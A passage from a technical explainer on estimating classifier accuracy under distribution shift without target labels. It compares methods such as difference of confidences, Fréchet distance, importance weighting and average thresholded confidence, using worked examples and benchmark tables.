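Every measure fails on ImageNet-A, and even the best, DoC, is off by 39 points. Accuracy falls by 87 points on average, so the networks can have been right on at most 13 per cent of these photographs. Average confidence missed the true accuracy by 48 points. If it erred upwards, as it usually does, it was between 48 and 61 per cent, which is lower than usual but still far too high.

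Much of this happens because the dataset's makers used a classifier's own predictions to find photographs that it would get wrong. Choosing photographs this way breaks the usual connection between confidence and accuracy, because it favours those that a network classifies confidently but wrongly. Few users will come across such a collection by accident, but someone who wants a content filter to fail could assemble one, and the estimate would give little warning.

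The proxy A-distance had an average error of 111 points. Accuracy lies between 0 and 100 per cent, so an error above 100 means that the regression predicted an impossible value. Guillory and colleagues evidently didn't limit predictions to this range. In practice an impossible estimate is useful, because it shows that the regression line does not apply to the dataset.

### Fitting on natural shifts

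Guillory and colleagues also reversed the test, fitting the lines on the six natural datasets. The rows for average confidence and DoC-Feat again involve no fitting.

| Measure | Noise and weather | Blur group | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 7.5 | 47.6 |
| DoC-Feat | 5.8 | 4.3 | 47.4 |
| DoC | 7.0 | 9.6 | 29.2 |
| DoE | 14.6 | 18.6 | 37.1 |
| Fréchet distance | 5.6 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
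| MMD | 8.3 | 6.0 | 72.4 |
| Rotation | 5.9 | 9.8 | 65.4 |
| Discriminator AUC | 14.5 | 11.8 | 72.3 |
| Proxy A-distance | 16.3 | 13.4 | 73.4 |

Using natural fitting sets reduced the error of difference of confidences (DoC) by a quarter on ImageNet-A but increased it on corruptions. The Fréchet distance was more accurate than DoC on both groups of corruptions, and on the blur group even average confidence was more accurate than DoC.

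DoC-Feat did better than the fitted version of DoC on both groups of corruptions, so the confidence itself was informative enough and the fitted line caused the extra error. This fits the optimistic errors in the other direction, since a line fitted on natural shifts will predict too large a gap for a blurred photograph if natural shifts have the steeper slope. Each line was also fitted on only six datasets, three of them versions of ImageNet-V2, so its slope depends heavily on the sketches and renditions.

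Puzzlingly, the Fréchet distance works well when the regression is fitted on natural shifts and tested on corruptions, but badly the other way round. Guillory and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why measures that do well on corruptions do badly on natural shifts. Such measures may mainly capture information about synthetic shifts, or fitting on synthetic data may give the regression the wrong relation. The Fréchet distance's good results after fitting on natural shifts don't show which explanation is right, because those tests were again on corruptions.

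### High correlation, poor prediction

The supplement plots each measure against the true accuracy gap, with one point for each pair of network and natural dataset. The confidence measures have the highest correlations with the gap. The discriminator measures come next, ahead of the Fréchet distance and MMD, although the discriminator measures gave the worst predictions on the same datasets.

The regression line has to be fitted to the corruptions rather than to the natural datasets. Suppose a discriminator's AUC runs from 0.90 to 1.00 on the corruptions while the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.50, so the slope is 4. A natural dataset with an AUC of 0.80 then has a predicted gap of 0.10 − 4 × 0.10 = −0.30, meaning the model should do 30 points better on it than on base data. Even if the natural datasets all lay close to a shallower line of their own, giving a high correlation, these predictions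 would be useless. Guillory and colleagues describe the discriminator measures as overfitted to the synthetic shifts.

The Fréchet distance and MMD have the opposite problem. They look uninformative in a plot of all twelve networks and all the test shifts together, but their correlations with the gap are much higher in a plot of ResNet-18 alone. Networks differ in the scale of their features, which need not affect their predictions. For example, doubling all the features of a network and halving the weights of its last layer doubles MMD but leaves the logits unchanged. Probabilities always run from 0 to 1, so confidence is easier to compare between networks. Since the regression method fits a separate line for each network, a pooled correlation is a poor reason to choose or discard a distance.

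### Where DoC does badly

With lines fitted on the noise and weather group, DoC gave better estimates than average confidence for six of the eight corruptions in the blur group, but worse ones for defocus blur and Gaussian blur. Guillory and colleagues do not identify the cause. The fitting group contains no blur, and defocus and Gaussian blur look alike, so the two poor results may amount to a single failure. Blur is common in practice, so anyone who expects out-of-focus pictures should include some in the fitting sets.

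DoC also helped less on networks trained with AugMix, which trains a network on many altered versions of each image to make it resistant to corruption. For the network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, DoC was no better than average confidence on natural shifts. That network's accuracy fell by an average of 20 points on the corruptions, compared with 33 across all the networks, and by 20 on natural shifts. Its training had made it much better at handling corrupted pictures but only slightly better at handling natural shifts. Corruptions are then a poor guide to how confidence and accuracy fall together on other data. This is a problem because developers who worry about shifts are the most likely to train this way.

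A single correction for the whole dataset works poorly when some classes are rare. In their work on safe deployment, Li and colleagues treat DoC as one of several methods that adjust average confidence to match accuracy on base data. They object that these methods treat all classes alike, although a network trained on unbalanced data tends to be overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. Suppose 90 per cent of base X-rays are healthy and the rest show pneumonia, and the model is overconfident by 2 points on the healthy images and underconfident by 10 on the others. Overall it is overconfident by 0.8 points. At a clinic where half the patients have pneumonia, it would be underconfident by 4 points, but DoC-Feat would still subtract 0.8, making the estimate nearly 5 points too low. Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate correction for each class in a tool called MOVAL,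 which also combines several confidence scores. This should help with label shift. It also allows users to estimate sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model finds, which matters more than accuracy when a model could be 90 per cent accurate by calling everyone healthy.

No measure based on confidence can detect a change in which answers are correct. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated risk decisions, points out that when P(y | x) changes, a model may remain confident in predictions that have become wrong. If the images stay the same and only the grading scale changes, DoC is exactly zero however much accuracy falls.

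DoC did worse in a more recent benchmark. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared eleven estimators on 18 groups of shifted images. DoC's average error was 12.7 points, slightly worse than the 12.3 of average confidence, while the best newer methods had errors between 6.5 and 8.5. On ImageNet, DoC's error was 9.0 points on corruptions and 6.3 on natural shifts, compared with 8.1 and 5.8 for average confidence. The benchmark includes labelled base data but no fitting sets, so its DoC is presumably DoC-Feat, and the result doesn't contradict what Guillory and colleagues found for the regression.

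DoC-Feat does not always improve on average confidence. If a network is slightly underconfident on base data, DoC-Feat adds to its average confidence on the target, so an estimate that was already too high becomes higher. The benchmark includes networks saved at various stages of training, some of which may well have been underconfident. Users can check for underconfidence before relying on the method, since measuring it requires only labels for the base data.

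The largest errors came from datasets in which a familiar class contains unfamiliar subtypes, such as new breeds of dog. DoC was off by about 20 to 22 points on these, compared with 9 to 12 when the subtypes were the same as in training. But on shifted digits it had the lowest error of all the estimators, at 2.0 points. The method that Li, Zhao and colleagues propose was the best overall but was off by 12.4 points on the digits.

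## Why a straight line fits, and when it cannot

Lines that Guillory and colleagues fitted on one group of corruptions worked well on another, but most of them failed on natural shifts. The regression method does not guarantee that the relationship between shift and accuracy is a straight line. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved the best-known theorem linking distance to error in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to two-class classifiers and limits how much the error can rise, but does not predict how much it will.

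### The upper bound

Let H be the family of classifiers that the model belongs to, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. For any classifier h in H,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_B(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(B, T) + \lambda$$

- ε_B(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of base and target inputs that h gets wrong.
- d_HΔH(B, T), the HΔH-divergence, compares how often classifiers disagree. Take two classifiers from H and find the share of base inputs and the share of target inputs on which their answers differ. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these shares over all pairs in H. It needs no labels.
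- λ, the best joint error, is the lowest sum of base error and target error that any one classifier in H achieves. It is large when no classifier in the family can handle both datasets, for instance because two hospitals grade the same image differently. Computing it requires target labels.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on base data by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on a base input only if one of them is wrong about it, so their disagreement rate on base data is at most ε_B(h) + ε_B(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

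Each step replaces a quantity with a larger one, so the bound can be very loose. On Elsahar and Gallé's reviews, PAD ranged from about 0.65 to 1. PAD estimates half the H-divergence, and the HΔH-divergence is at least as large as the H-divergence if the family includes a classifier that gives every input the same answer. The bound therefore allows the error to rise by 65 points or more even between the most similar domains. The fine-tuned sentiment models that Calderon and colleagues tested lost 3.45 points on average.

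The finite-sample version adds the term 4√[(2v ln 2m + ln(2/η))/m]. Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, 1 − η is the confidence level, and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. With v = 100, m = 10,000 and 95 per cent confidence, this term alone is about 1.8, which is more than the maximum possible error of 1.

*Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ajakan, Germain and colleagues, 2014) used an earlier form of the bound to motivate adversarial training, which lowers the divergence. But λ also depends on the features, and this training does not ensure that the target part of λ stays low. That may be why adversarial training reduced accuracy in Karouzos and colleagues' experiment.

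*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) makes a single model robust and then bounds its accuracy, instead of giving a bound for a whole family of models. The bound depends on the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the base inputs have to move to become the target inputs. Because the bound covers only one model, it doesn't have to allow for the worst pair of classifiers. But because it depends only on distance, it still has to allow for the most harmful shift of that size.

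### A worked example

Suppose a classifier uses a single feature x to separate two equally frequent classes. Within each class, x follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at −2 for one class and +2 for the other, and the classifier's threshold is 0. Base accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7 per cent, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Now every target input moves by δ. The mean moves by δ and the variance stays the same, so the Fréchet distance is δ². One class moves towards the threshold and the other away from it, so accuracy becomes

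$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(2 - \delta) + \Phi(2 + \delta)\right]$$

The last column of the table gives half the HΔH-divergence plus λ, where H contains every threshold on x.

| Move δ | Fréchet distance | Drop in accuracy (points) | Rise in error the bound allows (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.7 | 26.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 22.7 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 39.8 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 46.6 | 100.0 |

Up to a distance of 4, the drop is almost exactly proportional to the distance, at about 5.7 points per unit. The threshold is where the error is lowest, and near the minimum of a smooth curve, a small shift δ between the means raises the error in proportion to δ². The Fréchet distance is also δ², so for small δ the drop is about 0.054δ², or 5.4 points per unit of distance. Plotted against δ, the same four drops form an S-shaped curve. Whether a line fits therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure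 the discrepancy.

After that the curve flattens. The distance can keep growing, but the drop can't exceed 47.7 points, which it reaches when one class is entirely on the wrong side of the threshold. The bend is hardly visible in the Pearson correlation, which is 0.94 for the four points, yet the least-squares line through them predicts a 9-point drop for data that have not shifted.

If the threshold is slightly off, accuracy can rise or fall depending on which way the data shift. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is 96.3 per cent before any shift. Shifting the data by +0.5 raises it by 1.4 points and shifting them by −0.5 lowers it by 4.3 points, although the Fréchet distance is 0.25 in both cases.

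### Shifts in other directions

If the data instead shift by the same amounts along a second feature that the classifier ignores, the Fréchet distances are again 1, 4, 9 and 16, but accuracy doesn't change. A line fitted to the first two shifts in the table would wrongly predict a drop of 22.7 points at a distance of 4.

A shift can also go partly along each feature. If a shift of size δ makes an angle θ with the feature that matters, only the component along that feature, δ cos θ, affects the classifier. For small shifts, accuracy then falls by about 5.4 cos²θ points per unit of distance, so the slope at 45 degrees is half as steep. The slope is much steeper if the classes move towards each other, as they might under blur. When both centres move one unit towards the threshold, the overall mean stays the same and the Fréchet distance is only 0.68, but accuracy falls by 13.6 points, or about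 20 points per unit of distance. A plot that mixes these shifts shows several lines from the origin with different slopes.

The general formula shows why. Let p_B(x) and p_T(x) be the densities of input x in the base and target distributions, r(x) = p_T(x)/p_B(x) their ratio, and a(x) the probability that the model is right on x. If P(y | x) is unchanged and every target input could also occur in the base data,

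$$\text{gap} = \int a(x)\,\bigl(1 - r(x)\bigr)\, p_B(x)\, dx$$

The gap grows when inputs the model handles well become rarer and shrinks when they become more common. A distance between distributions depends on r but not on a, so it cannot show whether accuracy rose or fell. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on models for tabular data, uses a density-ratio integral to make the sign of the change explicit. It reports benign shifts in data on incomes and on the readmission of diabetes patients. Deng and Zheng's Caltech photographs, which were far from the base data but easy to classify, are a similar case.

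A change in P(y | x) adds a part that no distance between inputs can detect. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the two effects using a shared distribution, made up of inputs that occur in both datasets. Write R_B(x) and R_T(x) for the model's expected error on input x under the base and target labels, and E_B, E_S and E_T for averages over base, shared and target inputs. Then

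$$E_T[R_T] - E_B[R_B] = \bigl(E_S[R_B] - E_B[R_B]\bigr) + E_S[R_T - R_B] + \bigl(E_T[R_T] - E_S[R_T]\bigr)$$

The first and last parts come from the change in inputs, and the middle part comes from the change in labels. In the paper's example, a model that predicts employment is 70 per cent accurate on its training population and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland. Dividing this nine-point drop among the three parts requires labels from Maryland.

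### When a line is exact

The line is exactly straight when the target mixes base images with images that have one kind of corruption. Suppose a share α of the target images is blurred, and the model loses 30 points of accuracy and 20 points of average confidence on blurred images. On the mixture it loses 30α and 20α points, so the accuracy gap is 1.5 times the difference of confidences for any α. The distance between mean feature vectors is also proportional to α, so it gives a straight line too. The Fréchet distance includes the square of that distance, and this term is a quarter as large when half the images are blurred as when all of them are. If the target contains fog instead of blur, the lines are still straight but may have different slopes.

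In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) approximated this kind of shift with an image generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image resembling those in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They trained classifiers on images from one region of the space of possible lists and tested them on images from regions that overlapped it less and less. For many models, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the average distance from each test image to its nearest training image grew. The decline was consistent even where people could hardly see a difference between the images.

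The mixture argument may explain this result, because with less overlap a larger share of the test images lies outside the training region. Each series of test sets followed one controlled path, so the experiment supports a separate line for each kind of shift but doesn't show that different kinds share a line. Nearest-neighbour distance handles changes in class frequencies better than the Fréchet distance does, because a test set of only dogs, for example, is still close to the training dogs.

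The same reasoning may explain why Deng and Zheng's edited datasets lay so close to one curve. The same editing procedure produced them all, so most of them probably contained a similar mixture of harmful and harmless changes. Datasets of real photographs may have a different mixture.

Much of the recent theory about straight lines concerns the other plot, in which each point is a model. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) reviews several such results:

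- In a two-class mixture with enough features, base and target accuracies have a linear relation.
- The relation is approximately linear if accurate models get right most of what less accurate models get right.
- For squared error in a simplified kind of network, with random features and very many dimensions, the relation is exactly linear under one form of covariate shift.

The paper's own results extend to misclassification in a broader class of linear models, and allow for shifts that make the task easier or harder. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) studies when disagreement between models follows the same line as their error. All this work compares different models on the same two distributions, so it doesn't show that a single model's accuracy falls in a straight line as its data shift.

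The direction of the shift matters for that plot as well. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the line across models breaks when a linear classifier has small margins and puts weight on nuisance features, which have no bearing on the true label, and the shift moves those features, on average, against the classifier's weights. Such a shift can lower accuracy even if it leaves the useful features unchanged.

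### The condition for difference of confidences

For difference of confidences (DoC), the condition follows from the definitions. Write O for overconfidence, so that accuracy is average confidence minus O. Substituting this into the gap gives

$$\text{gap} = (AC_B - O_B) - (AC_T - O_T) = DoC + (O_T - O_B)$$

DoC without a regression is therefore exact when the model is equally overconfident on both datasets. A fitted line is exact when O_T − O_B = (w1 − 1)·DoC + w0. If the intercept is zero, the change in overconfidence must be proportional to DoC. In the earlier invented example, the slope of 1.5 is exact only if the model's overconfidence rises from 4 points to 10.

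(The sign is easy to get wrong. The appendix of *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) describes subtracting the difference of confidences from the base error, but a fall in confidence has to raise the estimated error.)

The two-class example shows how badly the condition can fail. Suppose the classifier outputs the true probability of each class in the base data, so it is perfectly calibrated there. As the data move by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, DoC is 2.0, 4.2, 1.9 and −1.1 points, while accuracy drops by 5.7, 22.7, 39.8 and 46.6 points. A DoC of about 2 points can therefore correspond to an accuracy drop of about 6 points or about 40. Once most of one class has crossed the threshold, the model's confidence in its wrong answers rises.

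DoC does better when the classes move towards each other. When each centre moves by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units, DoC is 2.6, 6.1 and 9.3 points, and accuracy drops by 4.4, 13.6 and 28.6 points. Both now rise together, but the drop grows faster, so a line fitted on mild shifts would underestimate the drop under severe ones. DoC is also correctly zero when the data move along the ignored feature, whereas the Fréchet distance rose even though accuracy did not fall.

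Good calibration over a collection of datasets doesn't guarantee that DoC will work. A model might be right 90 per cent of the time on one dataset and 60 per cent on another of the same size, but have an average confidence of 0.75 on both. Its average confidence over the two together is correct, but DoC is zero and the accuracy gap is 30 points. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) makes this point about language models that answer the same problem with different amounts of evidence. It sets a separate requirement, "evidence sensitivity", that confidence should change by as much as the success rate does.

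MOVAL corrects each class separately, so overconfidence has to stay the same only within each predicted class, and the model can predict some classes more often than before. In *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (2022), class-specific versions of several estimators were consistently more accurate across four tasks and 310 test settings, with 18 per cent less error on skin lesions. Li and colleagues note that the corrected confidences may need clipping to stay between 0 and 1. For example, subtracting a correction of 0.05 from a confidence of 0.03 gives −0.02. Clipping this to 0 raises the average slightly, so the estimate no longer follows the identity exactly.

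The condition seems to hold well enough in many experiments. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) found that DoC in most cases did unexpectedly well under both covariate shift and label shift.

### What the regression assumes

Any version of the regression needs three things to be true of the target:

- **Its shift resembles the fitting sets in direction.** The target doesn't have to contain the same edits, but a unit of discrepancy has to cost the same accuracy. Adding more fitting sets of the same kind does nothing to correct a wrong slope.
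- **Its discrepancy lies within their range.** A line through the first two rows of the table predicts a drop of 90.7 points at a distance of 16, which leaves an accuracy of 7 per cent. The true figure is 51 per cent. Confidence can level off too. According to *When to Trust a PFN*, the output of the models it studies converges to fixed class probabilities on inputs very far from the training data. DoC then stops changing, and accuracy depends on how common the one predicted class is.
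- **The model is the same.** In Friedman and Chowers' experiments the slope differed between models, and training on randomly altered images made it flatter, although a drop of around 10 points remained. Training of this kind also changes what counts as base data. Guillory and colleagues suspect that this affected their results for networks trained with AugMix, because their base images had none of the alterations that these networks saw in training.

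The user can check the range and the model without labels, but not whether the slope is right for the target.

### Too few datasets and too few images

Even when all three assumptions hold, a line fitted on few datasets is uncertain. For n fitting sets with discrepancies S_i and mean S̄, the standard error of a prediction at discrepancy S is

$$s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(S - \bar{S})^2}{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})^2}}$$

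where s measures the scatter of the points around the line. The hospital in the first section had four fitting sets lying very close to their line, with s = 0.6 points. The 95 per cent range for its estimate is still ±3.3 points at S = 3.5, and ±8.5 points at S = 9. This formula treats the fitting sets as independent, so it is too optimistic for a thousand edited copies of the same images.

Estimates of the Fréchet distance from a limited number of images are also too high on average. Random errors in the mean and covariance look like a shift, and squaring stops them from cancelling out. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that, with N images from a generator, the expected estimate is approximately the true distance plus K/N, where K depends on the generator. Two generators of identical design swapped places in the ranking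 as N changed. Using the same N for both does not solve this, because K differs between them. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that no estimator of this distance is unbiased for every distribution.

The bias can be large when there are many features. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the bias can grow as d²/n for d features and n images when the features are normally distributed and one distribution is known. In some of their tests on real image features, the usual estimate was still noticeably too high with 300,000 images.

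For d independent features with variance 1 and no shift, their formulas give an expected distance of about d(d + 1)/(4n) + d/n, where n is the number of images. With 100 features, this is about 2.6 for 1,000 images and 0.26 for 10,000. With 2,048 features, as in ResNet-50, it is about 21 even for 50,000 images.

The intercept absorbs much of this bias if the fitting sets and the target contain the same number of images, but the estimate can be badly off if their sizes differ. Suppose a hospital fits its line on sets of 10,000 images with 100 such features, then measures only 1,000 of its own X-rays. The measured distance is too high by about 2.4. If the line falls four percentage points per unit of distance, the accuracy estimate is more than nine points too low. Deng and Zheng gave each fitting set as many images as the seed set, so the same error could arise for a much smaller target. Their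 line was stable when they varied the number of images, perhaps because their shifts were large compared with the bias.

Average confidence is a simple mean, so it has no such bias. If confidences have a standard deviation of 0.25, a sample of 1,000 images estimates the average with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

Chong and Forsyth estimate the Fréchet distance at several sample sizes, plot the estimates against 1/N and extend the line to 1/N = 0. The simplest version that Chen and colleagues describe splits the images into two thirds and one third, then subtracts the smaller part's distance from twice the larger part's distance, which cancels the K/N term. A user can also cut every dataset to the same size and measure the distance for held-out base images of that size to see how much distance to expect with no shift.

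## What unlabelled data cannot reveal, and thresholded confidence

Collecting more target images makes the measured discrepancy more precise, but no number of unlabelled images shows which class each kind of image belongs to. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target without some assumption about how the data have shifted. They also propose an estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs no fitting sets.

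### One set of X-rays, two accuracies

Suppose a classifier can detect only whether a chest X-ray contains a shadow. Half the patients in the base data have pneumonia. A shadow appears on 90 per cent of the X-rays of patients with pneumonia and 30 per cent of the X-rays of those without it, so 60 per cent of all base X-rays have a shadow. The classifier predicts pneumonia exactly when there is a shadow, so its base accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80 per cent.

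At the new hospital, only 36 per cent of X-rays have a shadow. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **Label shift.** Pneumonia is rarer but looks the same. If π is the share of patients who have it, then 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.36, which gives π = 0.1. Accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72 per cent.
- **Covariate shift.** Shadows are rarer but mean the same. In the base data, 75 per cent of patients with a shadow have pneumonia, and 87.5 per cent of those without one do not. Accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 83 per cent.

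The unlabelled X-rays are identical whether accuracy has fallen by eight points or risen by three. Any discrepancy measure based on features or predictions therefore has the same value in both cases. A regression line turns that value into a single accuracy estimate, which must be wrong in at least one case.

Confidence doesn't help either. A classifier that reports the base probabilities, 0.75 and 0.875, as its confidence is perfectly calibrated on base data, and its average confidence at the new hospital is 0.83. This matches its accuracy there exactly under covariate shift but is 11 points too high under label shift. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) accordingly lists covariate shift as an assumption behind both average confidence and ATC.

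The two explanations sometimes give the same accuracy. In the previous section's two-class example, the classes were equally common and the threshold lay midway between them. If one class became more common, accuracy would stay at 97.7 per cent under either explanation.

### The identifiability result

Garg and colleagues assume complete knowledge of the base distribution, including its labels, and of how often each input occurs in the target. Even then, one can identify target accuracy for every classifier only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one possible P(y | x) on the target.

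One half of the proof is simple. Anyone who knows P(y | x) can calculate the classifier's accuracy by averaging its chance of being right over the target inputs. For the other half, suppose two versions of P(y | x) remain possible for a two-class problem. Consider a classifier that, wherever they differ, predicts the class to which the second version gives a higher probability than the first does. This classifier is more accurate if the second version is true than if the first is, but the unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine its accuracy.

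The proof uses a classifier chosen to fit the two versions, so some particular classifier's accuracy may still be identifiable without full knowledge of P(y | x) on the target, as in the midway example. But a general-purpose estimator cannot rely on this. Anyone who knew P(y | x) on the target could also build the best possible classifier by always choosing the most probable class. This is why Garg and colleagues describe estimating accuracy as being, in general, as hard as finding the optimal predictor.

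No estimator therefore works for every kind of shift. The model's accuracy at the new hospital is 83 per cent under covariate shift and 72 per cent under label shift, so an estimator that returns either figure is wrong under the other kind of shift. With no assumption about the shift, the accuracy could even be zero, since shadows might now appear on every healthy patient's X-ray and on no others.

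A later result extends the problem to prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to include the true one at a guaranteed rate. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that guaranteeing this rate for every class while keeping the lists useful also requires some restriction on the target's P(y | x). It gives covariate shift and label shift as sufficient examples, and leaves open whether there are others.

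### Importance weighting

If the user is willing to assume one kind of shift, importance weighting gives the accuracy directly. It reweights the labelled base examples until they resemble the target. Under covariate shift, each example's weight is the ratio of the target density to the base density at its input:

$$\text{target accuracy} = E_B\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_B(x)}\,\mathbb{1}(\text{prediction is correct})\right]$$

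Here 𝟙 equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and E_B averages over the base data. In the X-ray example, the weights are 0.36/0.60 = 0.6 for images with a shadow and 0.64/0.40 = 1.6 for the rest. Correctly predicted images with a shadow make up 45 per cent of all the base data, and correctly predicted images without one make up 35 per cent, so the estimate is 0.6 × 0.45 + 1.6 × 0.35 = 0.83.

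Under label shift, the weight depends on the class instead and equals p_T(y)/p_B(y). Pneumonia cases have a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the others 1.8, which gives 0.2 × 0.45 + 1.8 × 0.35 = 0.72.

The label-shift weights require the target's class frequencies, which the equation for π above gives when there are two classes. For any number of classes, *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) treats the target inputs as a mixture of the base classes and estimates the proportions. This works only if no class's distribution of inputs is a weighted combination of the others', because otherwise different proportions could produce the same mixture. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) allows the class frequencies to change by a different amount in each group of people. The target error then follows from each group's base error rates, its new class frequencies and its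 share of the target.

Under covariate shift, the base data must contain every kind of input found in the target, because weighting can't make up for missing examples. The labelled base examples may also be a biased selection, for instance if a hospital confirms diagnoses only for patients it sends for further tests. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) corrects for both the shift and the biased selection, but has to assume that which patients have labels is effectively random among those with the same recorded features.

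Large weights make the estimate unstable. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) repeats this common criticism. Suppose one kind of image makes up 0.1 per cent of the base data and 20 per cent of the target, so each such image has a weight of 200. A base set of 1,000 labelled images will contain about one of them, and the estimate will change by 20 percentage points depending on whether the classifier gets that image right.

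For photographs, estimating the density of every possible image is infeasible. The version that Garg and colleagues tested therefore sorts images into ten bins by the classifier's confidence, and weights the base accuracy in each bin by the share of target images that fall into it. If base accuracy were 60 per cent in one bin and 95 per cent in another, and half the target images fell into each, the estimate would be 77.5 per cent. This version assumes instead that predictions made with a given confidence are right as often on the target data as on the base data.

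### Average thresholded confidence

Deng and Zheng had counted a prediction as correct if its confidence exceeded a fixed threshold, and found no single threshold that suited every task. ATC chooses the threshold from labelled base data. Let s(x) be a score that is higher when the classifier is surer, either its confidence or the negative of its entropy. Then:

1. Find the threshold t for which the share of held-out base examples with s(x) < t equals the classifier's error on them.
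2. Take the share of target examples with s(x) < t as the estimated target error.

If the classifier is 80 per cent accurate on base data, for example, t is the score that a fifth of the base examples fall below. Suppose t is a confidence of 0.65. If 35 per cent of target images have a confidence below 0.65, the estimated accuracy is 65 per cent.

ATC uses only the order of the scores, so a confidence that is uniformly too high doesn't affect its estimate. With two classes, confidence and entropy rank the examples identically, and temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking, so ATC gives the same estimate with either score, scaled or not. With more classes, these choices can reorder the examples and change the estimate.

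The examples below the threshold need not be the ones that the classifier gets wrong. Some confident predictions are wrong and some hesitant ones are right, and t makes these two groups equally large on base data. On any dataset,

$$\text{true error} - \text{ATC's estimate} = P(\text{wrong},\, s \ge t) - P(\text{right},\, s < t)$$

ATC is therefore exact on the target if confident mistakes and low-confidence correct answers are still equally common there. If 18 per cent of target images are confident mistakes and 10 per cent are low-confidence correct answers, ATC overestimates accuracy by eight percentage points.

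### Results by type of shift

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with other estimators that need no fitting sets, including the version of DoC without regression. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points after temperature scaling. Most are for a DenseNet image classifier, but those for comments and reviews are for the language model DistilBERT, and those for digits are for a simple fully connected network.

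| Data and shift | Importance weighting | Average confidence | DoC | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 5.74 | 6.89 | 6.07 | 3.02 | 2.85 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 10.20 | 11.91 | 11.08 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
| ImageNet, natural | 6.50 | 6.02 | 5.76 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 10.12 | 8.51 | 7.90 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| Digits, other collections | 15.99 | 14.81 | 14.56 | 2.40 | 3.50 |
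| Satellite images, later years | 4.31 | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Cell images, other batches | 5.72 | 4.84 | 5.98 | 4.56 | 4.47 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.29 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Toxic comments, by group mentioned | 10.80 | 11.03 | 10.99 | 7.14 | 7.14 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 11.05 | 10.46 | 10.14 | 3.95 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.96 | 26.11 | 25.73 | 14.49 | 11.39 |

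ATC has the lowest error in every row, but its lead varies widely. On ImageNet's natural shifts, the error of ATC's entropy version is about a seventh of DoC's. On cell images, even plain average confidence has an error within half a point of ATC's.

Temperature scaling reduced the error of most estimators, often by several points. An exception was the entropy version on ImageNet corruptions, where scaling raised the error from 2.61 to 4.89. A user without target labels would not have known to skip the scaling in that case.

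### A line that did not transfer

Garg and colleagues also object to regression itself, because the fitted line can change with the kind of shift. Even if a discrepancy is strongly related to accuracy, a developer must know a good deal about the shift before the model goes into use to choose labelled fitting sets that follow the target's line.

Garg and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Living-17, one of four datasets in the BREEDS benchmark. Living-17 groups ImageNet classes into 17 broader ones, with different subtypes in the training and test data. They fitted a line to DoC on natural shifts and corruptions of the training subtypes, then tested it on the same kinds of shift with subtypes absent from training.

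The fitted line had an average error of 13.26 points. Without regression, DoC was off by 24.41 points and ATC by 10.22. When plotted, familiar and new subtypes lay along clearly different lines, so the relation fitted by the regression did not hold on the target.

This is a failure, but using regression was still far better than not using it. Fitting the line cut DoC's error by nearly half on Living-17 and by 39 to 61 per cent on the other three collections. Fitted DoC was close behind ATC on Entity-13, with an error of 8.63 against 8.01, and further behind on Entity-30 (12.28 against 10.21), but it did better than ATC on Nonliving-26 (18.13 against 19.37). An error of 10 to 20 points would be too large for most purposes, whichever method produced it.

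### When the threshold stays put

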